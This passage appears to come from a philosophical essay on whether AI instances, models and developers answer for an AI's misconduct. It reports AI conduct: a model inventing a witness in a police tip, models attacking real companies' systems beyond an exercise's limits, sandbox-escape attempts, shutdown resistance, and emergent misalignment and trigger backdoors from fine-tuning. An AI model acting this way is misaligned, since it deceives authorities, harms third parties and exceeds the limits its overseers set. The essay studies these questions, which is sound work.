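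Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will sometimes have to penalise AI agents directly, and that a penalty must fall on the agent that did wrong in order to deter it. This counts against penalising the detective's Claude for another instance's tip. But it doesn't make instances good targets. Arbel and colleagues deny that goals reliably belong to a model, an instance or a thread, and an instance about to finish its task has little to lose. They propose a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by humans, whose property a court could take.

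One reply is that a missing culprit does not make anyone else guilty. When a burglar dies before trial, prosecutors don't charge his brother. Under the instance view, the police can still go to Anthropic.

The sender may also be recoverable. The probabilities for its next words depend only on w and x, so if Anthropic kept the full context, it could load that context into Haiku 4.5 and continue from where the task stopped. On Chalmers's account, this would apparently be the same thread, and the detective could question it, though its explanation might be wrong. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) observes that a dialogue's history can be reconstructed, but asks which process "must live through the consequences attributed to the character". A resumed instance would not have lived through any of them. It could help explain what happened, but it is hard to see what it would lose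 from a penalty.

A more radical reply is to deny that an agent must have performed an act to be responsible for it. In *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015), Jeff Sebo argues that an agent can be responsible for an act it did not perform, even if every agent lasts only a few seconds. Many agents could then answer for the tip, but accepting this reply would mean giving up the instance view's main principle.

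### Responsibility without identity

Shoemaker offers a less drastic way to separate responsibility from identity. On this approach, responsibility depends on whether an act is one's own, and that need not depend on being the same person as whoever performed it. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man named Johann enters a fugue state and emerges as Sebastian, with a completely different psychology. It is hard to believe that Sebastian owns what Johann did, even though they share a body. In another example, a brain injury breaks someone's psychological continuity, but an earlier act may still be theirs if it came from a central part of their character that survived.

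This helps the instance view handle copies and resumed conversations. Y and Z can both own the robbery although neither is X, and a resumed instance can own the tip without anyone first proving that it is numerically the same as the sender. But if acts belong to whoever has the character they came from, a Haiku 4.5 instance talking to the detective would also own the acts of other instances with the same character, which the instance view denies.

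Defenders can point out that in Shoemaker's cases the later person descends from the one who acted. The detective's instance does not descend from the sender, and two people with the same bad temper do not answer for each other's punches. This is a good reply if the instances merely resemble each other, but it is weaker against the objection that the same weights produced both. Parfit's work doesn't settle this either. *A Response* (Parfit 1987) claims only that giving up our usual beliefs about identity "might affect some of our emotions and moral principles".

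### What the detective's instance should say

If the detective asks "Did you send this?", a bare "no" is true on this view but could mislead the detective into thinking that Claude was not involved. Beckmann and Butlin mention Murray Shanahan's suggestion that a model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts, so the instance should make clear what it means by the word. With web search, it might say: "No. By 'I' I mean the Claude in this conversation, and I haven't sent your department anything. According to Anthropic, another instance, running Haiku 4.5, sent it on July 18, and it shouldn't have. I can't apologise for that as something I did, but I'm sorry your department had to deal with it, and I can help you work out what to ask Anthropic."

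Unlike the makers' view, this view puts some blame on an instance. Shoemaker's entry notes that an accomplice is responsible for helping with a crime, not for the crime itself. Similarly, an instance that gives careless instructions to its copies answers for the instructions. The detective's Claude also answers for its own conduct, so if it got the date of the tip wrong, it would owe the detective an apology.

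## The view that shared weights mean shared fault, and how far it reaches

Two instances of Haiku 4.5 run on the same weights, so whatever led one to invent a witness is also in the other, whereas two bad-tempered people each have their own temper. On the shared-fault view, this matters more than which instance submitted the form. When someone lies to the police, we blame them for the dishonesty that the lie reveals. If that dishonesty is in the weights, the false tip has revealed a fault in every instance that runs on them, perhaps including the one the detective is talking to.

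### Blaming an attitude

The philosopher Gary Watson introduced the distinction between attributability and accountability, as Levy notes in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith see less difference between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* groups them with the attributionists, who hold that people are open to blame for whatever reflects their own judgements about what matters. On their view, neither a terrible upbringing nor a lack of control over an attitude excuses a person.

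Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that we are responsible for whatever it makes sense to ask us to justify. It makes sense to ask you to justify contempt for a colleague, even if you never chose to feel it, but not to ask you to justify your height. Smith discusses a husband who buys his wife carnations every anniversary, although she dislikes them and keeps hinting that she would like something else. He means no harm, but he is answerable because his conduct shows how little weight he gives to her wishes.

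This account suits the shared-fault view. Someone can be at fault for an attitude without acting on it, so the detective's instance could be at fault even if it sent nothing. Smith also says that people can be answerable for something without remembering their reasons for it, so the instance's lack of memory is no defence.

But Smith does not think that we blame people for traits themselves. When we call an employer racist, we hold them responsible for their contempt and for refusing to hire people, not for a separate trait of racism. People also aren't at fault for everything that explains their behaviour. Obsessive-compulsive disorder may keep someone from visiting a friend in hospital, and we stop calling them a coward once we know about it. So it isn't enough to show that Haiku 4.5's weights make false tips likely. The tendency has to reflect something like a judgement about reasons,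 such as treating it as more important to complete a form than to fill it in truthfully.

Anthropic replayed the cybersecurity incidents with edited transcripts, and the results help to show whether the models were acting on a judgement or a compulsion. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that it took to be part of its exercise. In the unedited replays, it kept interacting with the company's systems about 69% of the time. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Claude Mythos 5 had carried on despite strong hints that its target was real, but when one line stated this outright, it always gave up its planned route.

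These results look more like bad judgement than compulsion. Another result is harder to classify. A reminder of which systems the exercise covered stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A person might also carry on despite an earlier reminder, out of stubbornness or habit, and Smith's account would treat the two differently.

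Susan Wolf's objection to theories of this kind is about where a person's character came from. In her example, a dictator raises his son JoJo to be a sadist, and JoJo grows up wanting to be exactly what he is. His cruelty expresses his values, but Wolf doubts it is fair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that those values are bad. Training shapes a model at least as thoroughly as JoJo's upbringing shaped him. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible and one trained without them. Staff found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now says that leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

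Attributionists can reply that Anthropic's mistake explains the fault without removing it. A more cautious answer, based on Watson's distinction, is that the conduct is attributable to the model, but it may be unfair to penalize the model for it. Either way, Anthropic is answerable for its own decision.

### The luck of getting a different prompt

Defenders of the shared-fault view would say that the detective's instance has avoided wrongdoing only by luck, because nobody gave it a murder page and a form to fill in.

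Michael Zimmerman makes this argument about people. *Moral Luck Defended* (Hanna 2012) describes his example of two assassins, George and Georg, who are alike in every way that matters. George shoots his target, and Georg would have done the same if a truck had not blocked his view. Zimmerman holds that they are equally culpable because neither controlled the truck. *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility* (Hartman) discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of two judges who would each take a bribe, though only one is offered it.

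The argument seems to fit models better than people. Some philosophers deny that there is any fact about what a person would freely have done in another situation. But for a model, the probability p(y | x, w) is well defined, and anyone with the weights and the context can estimate it by running the model repeatedly. In one case that Anthropic replayed, an internal research model had stopped its attack on realising that the target was real. When the researchers restarted it from that moment, it backed down in only about 5.5% of the replays, so it was good luck that the original instance did the right thing.

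Still, being likely to do wrong is not the same as being guilty. Zimmerman suggests that if there was a 99% chance that Georg would have fired, then either he is 99% as responsible as George or there is a 99% chance that he is just as responsible. Hanna imagines that the truck moves and Georg decides not to shoot. Georg is clearly not 99% as guilty as a murderer, although he had been likely to fire. To avoid implying that he is, Zimmerman would have to say that Georg was guilty until he held his fire, which Hanna finds absurd. On that view, in the earlier illustration where Haiku 4.5 has a one in fifty chance of sending a false tip, the detective's instance would be 2% guilty until it came across a suitable form and left it alone.

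Hanna's other examples suggest that what someone does about a weakness matters. Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past it, so he takes another route. It seems wrong to call him as bad as someone who breaks the promise. A Claude that knew about the false tip, and therefore checked every claim before submitting a form, would be in a similar position. Jenny lives in a peaceful utopia but would collaborate if she were somewhere like Nazi Germany. Hanna does not think Jenny is as culpable as a real collaborator, because those circumstances are too remote from her life. Similarly, a determined user may be able to talk a model into something it would never otherwise do, but that gives little reason to blame the model's ordinary instances.

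Hartman adds that this kind of blame has no limit. Any of us would do terrible things in endless situations and good things in endless others, so we would all be endlessly blameworthy and endlessly praiseworthy. The problem is less hypothetical for a model, because its other instances actually encounter an enormous variety of situations. Each instance would have to own every harm that any instance had done, along with the harms they would do in response to prompts nobody had tried yet.

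The shared-fault view can escape most of this by claiming only that instances share a fault, while the acts that come from it remain separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that, according to some philosophers, luck can change what people are responsible for without changing how blameworthy they are. In one of Hartman's cases, a drunk driver either hits a kerb or kills a pedestrian. Zimmerman thinks the driver is equally blameworthy in both versions but responsible for more in the second. Similarly, the detective's instance could have the same flaw as the sender while only the sender is responsible for a false tip. Hanna would not accept equal blame even then, but does grant that Georg's character and intentions reflect badly on him, and the narrower view needs little more than that.

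### How often Mythos 5 did it again

If instances share a fault, it should show up in more than one of them. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs of the same test attacked the same real company, which suggests the first attack was not a fluke. The Mythos 5 incident involved a single run, so Anthropic tried to recreate it in a simulation.

An AI auditor built the scenario and looked for ways to draw out bad behaviour. It gave each model a security exercise, set on a simulated internet, that the model could solve only by going outside the task's limits. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did at least one thing such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. If each figure comes from 150 runs, chance could easily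 shift it by six or seven percentage points. The gap between the two newer models is therefore too small to tell them apart, but Mythos 5 did much worse than both.

These percentages come from an auditor that was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so they don't forecast what the models would do to real people. Anthropic does not know how often an impossible task with unclear limits comes up in ordinary use, and the models were right that the setting was fake. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did serious harm, it treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people on them were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only when they had written that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious even about the exact ranking of the models, because the ranking depends on how the auditor works.

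A second set of scenarios tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, when they could not finish a task inside it.

| Model | Runs with severe harm in the security exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
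| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models rank quite differently from column to column. Sonnet 4.6 looks fairly safe in the security exercise but is the worst of the eight in the sandbox. So "recklessness" is too broad a name for what the weights contain, and a claim that two models share a fault has to specify the kind of situation.

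Context also changes how a model interprets the same evidence. Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the real incident and showed them one at a time to fresh instances of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The instance in the incident had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. The tendency to lose sight of evidence during a long task belongs to the weights these instances share. A fresh instance could fairly argue that it would have recognized the systems as real, but it would have been judging from outside, without hours of work invested in the task.

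### What one bad run can show

Whether a shocking incident is good evidence that a model is fundamentally flawed depends on how the incident came to light.

Suppose we are considering two hypotheses about a set of weights. On the bad hypothesis, B, the model misbehaves in 80% of runs of a certain kind. On the good hypothesis, G, it does so in 1%. Before seeing any runs, we give B a probability of 5% and G a probability of 95%. We then pick one run at random, and it goes wrong. Bayes' theorem tells us how to update:

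P(B | bad run) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0400 / 0.0495 ≈ 0.81

One bad run, picked at random, raises the probability of B from 5% to about 81%, because a bad run is eighty times as likely on B as on G.

Now suppose someone searches 1,000 runs and tells us only that they found a bad one. The chance of at least one bad run is 1 − 0.20¹⁰⁰⁰ under B, which is almost exactly 1, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ under G, or about 99.996%. Because the discovery is almost certain under both hypotheses, the probability of B stays at about 5%. The bad run may be as alarming to read as the one picked at random, but finding it this way is almost no evidence about the rate.

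We would expect about 800 bad runs under B and about ten under G. If the searchers had checked every run properly and found only one bad one, that would practically rule out B, and the scandal would be evidence in the model's favour.

Anthropic's own search was much larger. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no incident as severe as the four it already knew about, which came from seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million would give a meaningless rate, because in most of the transcripts the model never had a chance to do anything similar. The simulation was useful because every run presented the model with much the same temptation.

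Similarly, the Philadelphia tip shows that Haiku 4.5 can invent a witness, but not whether it would do so once in two attempts or once in ten thousand. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the model many times on the same page with the same instructions, with the form disconnected from the police, and count how often it invents one.

If the rate were very low, the shared-fault view would barely apply to the tip, but that wouldn't necessarily excuse the sender. Reis-Dennis (2017) argues in *Responsibility and the shallow self* that blame can be justified even when an act reveals nothing significant about a person's deeper values. On that account, an instance could be to blame for a freak tip even if no other instance shared the fault.

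### Fine-tunes can acquire faults of their own

When someone trains the weights further, a fault in the resulting model may have been in the original or may be new. The clearest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly on many unrelated ones.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), gives the main figures. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humanity, while the original gave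 none.

*Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper on this research, reports that the effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The code itself therefore does not seem to have caused the effect. The model seems to have learned something about the intent behind the code as well as how to write it.

GPT-4o therefore has no share in its fine-tune's fault by the shared-fault view's own standard, because it did not show the disposition in the tests, despite having the same architecture and nearly the same history. An Anthropic experiment supports a similar conclusion. None of the company's released models attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs.

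Later work complicates this, because some of what goes wrong may already be present in the parent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced the effect to a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned behaviour up to 45.4% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

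So the parent arguably contains a villainous persona that the fine-tuning brought out, but that is weak grounds for blaming the parent. To bring out the persona without further training, researchers had to alter the model's internals. Similarly, a person who became cruel only when a surgeon stimulated part of their brain would not be a cruel person. Hanna's Jenny is closer to being at fault, since she would collaborate without anyone altering her.

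A fairer way to divide the fault is to measure what the fine-tuning changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises existing safety tests for giving only a model's final score, which mixes faults the parent already had with those the new training caused. It compares each fine-tune with its parent and with a matched fine-tune on harmless data. In an invented example, a parent model deceives users in 5% of conversations, a harmless fine-tune does so in 8% and a harmful one in 25%. Five points were there already, three come from fine-tuning of any kind, and seventeen come from the harmful data. The parent's instances would share only the fault behind the first five points.

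The person who fine-tuned the model may not have foreseen that training it on one kind of harmful data would make it harmful in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a survey failed to predict this effect. It offers a partial explanation: becoming generally bad is a more stable and efficient solution for the model than learning to be bad at one thing. Why this is so is still disputed. But a company that fine-tunes a model on harmful data now can no longer claim not to know about the risk.

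European law distinguishes a fine-tuned model from its parent by how much computing the modification took. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, adds that the new provider's duties cover only the modification. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026, and sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

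The threshold is practical for deciding who has to do the paperwork, but it is a poor guide to fault. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on anyone trains. A company could therefore change a model's character completely while using far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

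### Reform or replacement

A newer version that does less harm than an older one could be the old model reformed or a different model. If Opus 5 is a reformed Mythos 5, it still has something to answer for, as a former thief does. If it is a replacement, it is no more responsible for the old model's conduct than a new employee is for the misconduct of the person who had the job before.

The case for reform is strongest within a single course of training. Anthropic scored its models from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the model continue its task. A copy of Mythos 5 from midway through part of its training had a median score of 6, and the finished model scored 4. A second branch from the same copy, with more training on when to stop, scored 2. Each branch developed from the earlier weights in small steps, much as a person's character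 changes over years.

But reform usually involves recognising a wrong and changing because of it. Anthropic had not been measuring biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, and it thinks the low scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 came from training changes made for other reasons, not to correct what Mythos 5 had done. Older models also did better than these two. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all did serious harm in the security exercise less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so Mythos 5 looks more like an exception than an early stage in a steady improvement.

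Newer models also gave mixed results when put into the old situation. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its attack and had Mythos 5 and newer models take the next turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But at a similar moment in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. These replays are only a rough guide to what each newer model would do from the start, because it was continuing another model's work for a single turn.

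Under European law, according to Orrick's summary, further development by the original company always counts as part of the same model's life, never as a new model. This rule makes sense if the aim is to stop a company from escaping its duties by changing a version number. On the shared-fault view, though, a successor shares the fault to the extent that it would still do the same thing, regardless of its name or maker.

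### A graded rule

This suggests a rule that covers all four degrees of distance. Let r(w) be the proportion of runs in which a model with weights w does the harmful thing, in situations like the one where the harm occurred. If the model that did the harm has weights w₁ and the one now being asked about it has weights w₂, then the second model's share in the fault is

s = r(w₂) / r(w₁), up to a maximum of 1.

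The rule applies only if both models got the disposition from the same or related training and the behaviour responds to reasons well enough to count as a judgement. The share is in the flaw rather than the act, and it is a rough measure of how much remains, not an exact quantity of guilt.

Another conversation with the same weights gets s = 1, regardless of the operator or safeguards. GPT-4o gets 0 for its fine-tune's opinions about enslaving humanity. Mythos 5.1 gets 0.33 / 0.82, or about 0.4, for the harm in the security exercise.

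That last figure depends on which test we use, and the rule doesn't settle that. The real incident included both kinds of misconduct. If we decide that the sandbox scenarios better match what Mythos 5 did, Mythos 5.1 gets 0, because it never tried to leave the sandbox. Tests can also miss a disposition entirely. Betley's group trained models that became misaligned only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, so anyone who tested them without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

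The rule also has odd consequences. It gives Opus 4.7 a share of 0.22 / 0.82, or about a quarter, in a fault that came to light in a later model. And a rival company's model might misbehave exactly as often as Mythos 5 without anyone thinking that it should answer for Anthropic's incident. The requirement of related training excludes the rival, but it is hard to justify if we are blaming the disposition, because the rival has that too. Anyone who insists on the requirement seems to care about how the models are connected as well as what they are like.

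In most cases nobody will know r. Without a measurement, a model's admission or denial of a shared fault is a guess. The rule is therefore more useful to a developer deciding what to test and retrain than to an instance in the middle of a conversation.

### What the shared-fault view would have Claude tell the detective

If the detective's app runs a newer Claude, on this view it should admit that it doesn't know how much of the fault it shares. After searching the web and finding no test that settles this, it might say: "An earlier Claude model, Haiku 4.5, sent that tip. I'm a later version and I have no record of it. Inventing a witness was wrong, and I can't promise I wouldn't do the same, because I haven't found any measurement of how often either of us does it. If I have that tendency, it's my fault as well as the older model's. Could you check anything I write for you about a case,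 and ask Anthropic to run both models on that page and give you the numbers?"

If the app runs Haiku 4.5, the model should admit more: "Another instance sent it, but we run on the same weights, so whatever made it willing to invent a witness is in me too. I'm sorry about that. I don't know how likely I am to do it again, so I won't send anything to your department without showing you first."

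## The view that a model can answer for others without being at fault

People often answer for things they did not do. A new head teacher apologises to former pupils for bullying that a predecessor ignored. A mother pays for a neighbour's window that her son broke. Neither needs to share the flaw that led to the harm. If a model could answer for another model's conduct in the same way, the detective would not have to wait for someone to measure how often each Claude invents witnesses.

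The head teacher's job gives them the authority to speak for the school, which was already answerable. The mother speaks only for herself and takes on a responsibility she could have refused. So one could argue that the detective's Claude can answer for the tip either because it belongs to or speaks for a larger body that is answerable, or because it takes on the responsibility itself.

Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, rejects both, taking as the most certain ethical principle that nobody can be responsible, "in the properly ethical sense, for the conduct of another". Defenders of the view can agree if "responsible" means "at fault", since they don't think the head teacher is at fault either. But they have to show that answering for others without being at fault is still a kind of responsibility.

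### What makes a group an agent

A group can answer for a harm only if there is a group there to do the answering. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on the book with Pettit and gives three conditions that any agent has to meet:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
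- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

Meeting these makes something an agent, but not yet a responsible one, which also takes moral judgement and control.

A group agent meets the conditions as a whole. List argues that economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that this is a provisional reason to think they are agents. People who happen to be walking down the same street aren't a group agent, because treating them as one would explain nothing. Workers on strike aren't one either. They act together, but the agents are still the individual workers. Moen is less convinced, because a group may end up with false beliefs, and treating it as an agent then won't help explain or predict what it does.

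A group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to send a tip to the police, and their rule is to send it only if the sighting is genuine and the form is the right place for it.

| | Is the sighting genuine? | Is this the right form? | Should we send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
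| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team votes on the first two questions and then applies its rule, it sends the tip, although two of its three members think it should not. If it votes directly on sending, it doesn't. List uses such formal results to argue that a group's view is more than a count of its members' views, and adds that in extreme cases a group can hold a view that none of its members shares. It would be odd to blame B and C for the tip. The team's way of deciding produced it, so it seems the team should answer for it.

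### Three groups that Claude might belong to

The most obvious candidate is the set of all instances of Haiku 4.5. The weights give every instance much the same initial beliefs and goals, but the instances don't share what they learn and never form a view together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains Peter French's distinction between aggregates and conglomerates. An aggregate is a loose collection, such as a crowd at a car accident, or a set of people with something in common, such as veterans of the Korean War. Any responsibility falls on its members individually. A conglomerate, such as a university, has procedures for making decisions and keeps its identity as its members change. The instances of Haiku 4.5 look much more like an aggregate of the second kind, such as the veterans, than like a conglomerate.

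Arbel and colleagues use a looser test, which counts AIs by their goals. An "indexical" goal is achieved only if the agent achieves it itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. If all the instances of a model wanted the same result and did not mind which of them achieved it, this test might treat them as one agent. A little evidence suggests that some models tend toward such non-indexical goals. In experiments by Palisade Research, models that already resisted being shut down did so more when their instructions described them as the only copy. But on List's account, villagers who all want a well and don't mind who digs it are still not a group agent.

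A coordinated team of agents has a better claim to being a group agent. One agent may assign the work while the others report to a shared record, and the team may change its plan when something fails. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several AI agents email accounts, lasting memory and a computer each, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. One agent, Doug, had learned how to download research papers and taught another, Mira, whose computer was set up differently. On another occasion, one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two worked out a joint safety policy. If a policy like that went on to govern what both did, the pair would begin to look like a small group agent, and either could say "we" about the pair's conduct. This doesn't help the detective, whose Claude was never in a team with the sender.

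That leaves Anthropic together with its models. Anthropic is a group agent if any company is. Whether a model can be a member of a group agent is a fairly new question. PhilEvents' announcement of a philosophy workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, lists it among the topics. The University of Oxford's programme for the workshop (2025), which has the same title, opens with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of humans and AIs could be blameworthy.

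*Responsibility of Groups* argues that members are personally responsible for a group's acts when they freely help to form its ethos. An Anthropic employee can argue about how the company tests its models, and can resign. Claude had no comparable say in Anthropic's values, which is one reason to doubt that it shares the company's responsibility. But Anthropic can still be answerable, and it could answer through Claude.

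### Liability without guilt

In 1968 the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four ways in which a group might be liable for a harm, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with examples. In the first, the whole group is held liable for what a few members did, even though the rest did nothing wrong, as when the US Navy cancels shore leave for everyone on a ship because several sailors misbehaved. In the second, every member has the same fault but only one causes harm, as when many people drive home drunk and one of them hits someone. In the third, each member contributes something to the harm, as may happen in a mob. In the fourth, the fault belongs to the group itself and can't be divided among its members.

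The drunk-driver example repeats the shared-fault view. The mob example doesn't apply, because the detective's instance contributed nothing to the tip. Fault in the group itself fits Anthropic well. List gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the ferry company, yet the courts never found anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Similarly, the missing line in Haiku 4.5's instructions may not have been any one employee's fault, but Anthropic could still be at fault for working in a way that allowed the omission.

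Only the Navy's arrangement could make the detective's Claude liable. Feinberg thought such arrangements depend on solidarity, meaning that the interests of a group's members are so closely linked that they share gains and losses anyway. Clans in very harsh places may live like this. Sailors apparently do not, since according to the encyclopedia the punishment hurts morale and mostly fails to work. The interests of a model's instances are even less closely linked. If the police blocked one instance from their website, the others would be no worse off. Retraining does affect every later use of the weights, but Anthropic can justify it as a repair without holding anyone liable.

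In *Collective Responsibility*, a reply to Feinberg published after her death, Hannah Arendt (1987) agrees with him that people can be responsible for things they have not done, but cannot be guilty of them. She writes that guilt "is strictly personal" and refers to an act, "not to intentions or potentialities". If she is right, the shared-fault view is wrong to blame an instance for what it would have done.

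For Arendt, responsibility without guilt comes from belonging to a political community. A German born in 1960 is not guilty of any Nazi crime, but belongs to a state that owed reparations for those crimes and helps pay them through taxes. This idea is hard to apply to Claude. An instance can't leave its model family, just as most people can't easily leave their country, but it has no vote, pays no taxes and takes no part in public life. The idea fits Anthropic's staff better. Someone who joined the company in November had nothing to do with the tip, but shares the company's obligation to the police.

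Larry May extends this kind of responsibility. People's attitudes develop within their communities, so May thinks each member should feel responsible for what the others do. Someone who helps to sustain a climate of racism bears some responsibility for racist violence, even if they were nowhere near it. Instances don't influence one another like this while they run. Their output might influence a later model if a developer trained it on that output, but the detective's Claude came too late to have influenced Haiku 4.5.

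### Who may apologise for someone else

In 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, apologised for Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot dead thirteen civilians in Londonderry in 1972. Cameron was five years old at the time of the shootings, but his apology was real because the British state was still answerable for what its soldiers had done, and a prime minister can speak for the state. The government also backed the apology. If a tourist had said the same thing to the families, it would have been an expression of sympathy, not an apology.

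Grok's letter of regret fails this test, because xAI had not asked Grok to speak for it. If xAI's executives had approved the letter and told Grok to publish it, it would have been an apology from xAI. Magnus and colleagues' doubts about whether a chatbot has beliefs would not matter in that case, because the beliefs and commitments would be the company's, as they are with a press release.

Standing of this kind comes with a role, and the role need not depend on the weights. Suppose that an airline replaces a chatbot built on Claude with one built on GPT. If the old chatbot misquoted a fare, the new one has standing to say "we gave you the wrong price, and we're sorry", even though another developer trained it, provided the airline has authorised it to deal with such complaints. But an instance of Haiku 4.5 in a bank's app, with the same weights as the instance that sent the tip, has no standing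 to apologise to the Philadelphia police, because it can't speak for Anthropic, though it might speak for the bank. The four degrees of distance are therefore a poor guide to which models may apologise.

The person receiving the apology may have no way to check the speaker's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap" in current technical standards, which can establish that an AI agent has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it the authority to act. Moffatt's case suggests that a tribunal may still hold a company to what its chatbot writes. But the detective would be worse off with an apology that Anthropic later disowned than with none, so a model that speaks for a company should make clear that it has the authority to do so.

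### Finding the right AI to penalise

An apology on a company's behalf settles who speaks, but not who should pay for any damage. Arbel and colleagues divide the question of who should pay into two problems. The first, thin identity, is tying each AI action to a human or company that can answer for it. Banks solve a similar problem when they check who their customers are. The second, thick identity, is sorting AIs into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can act on the AIs themselves.

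The problem of thin identity didn't last in Philadelphia, because after 72 days Anthropic traced the tip to its own test. Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity will often not be enough. They imagine that a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Walmart. Walmart usually can't foresee the rampage, whereas the employee can prevent it simply by not doing it. They expect owners of AI agents to be in Walmart's position more and more often, as agents work for longer with less supervision.

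A penalty deters only if it reaches the right agent. One illustration uses identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this won't deter her. Now suppose both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to everything Betty does and take the punishment, leaving Betty free to pursue what they both want. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, where it must punish both. If models cared about their copies as Anna cares about Betty in the second case, a Claude that was quick to confess on behalf of other Claudes could be protecting them.

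Compensation is less demanding than deterrence. Arbel and colleagues mention a paternity case in Brazil in which a DNA test couldn't tell which of two identical twins was the father, and neither man would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support, so one of them presumably paid for a child who wasn't his, but the child got the money.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues think that their proposed AI-run company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, would solve both problems. A human owner, whose name is on a public register, sets up the company and gives an AI manager a secure digital key. The manager can then pass limited permissions to other AIs. For example, one instance might be allowed to inspect a network's settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. The A-corp can own property, sign contracts and be sued. The law would treat anything an AI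 did with the company's credentials as the company's own act, so the A-corp could not use the defense that an instance had gone beyond its instructions.

The credentials establish thin identity by tying every act to a human owner. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on the fact that an AI needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue any goal. If a manager hands out permissions carelessly, an AI with other goals may spend the company's money or involve it in a lawsuit. They expect careful managers to share control only with AIs whose goals match their own, and badly run A-corps to go bankrupt. Over time, the surviving A-corps would each pursue a coherent set of goals, and a fine would set back the goals of whichever AIs were in charge.

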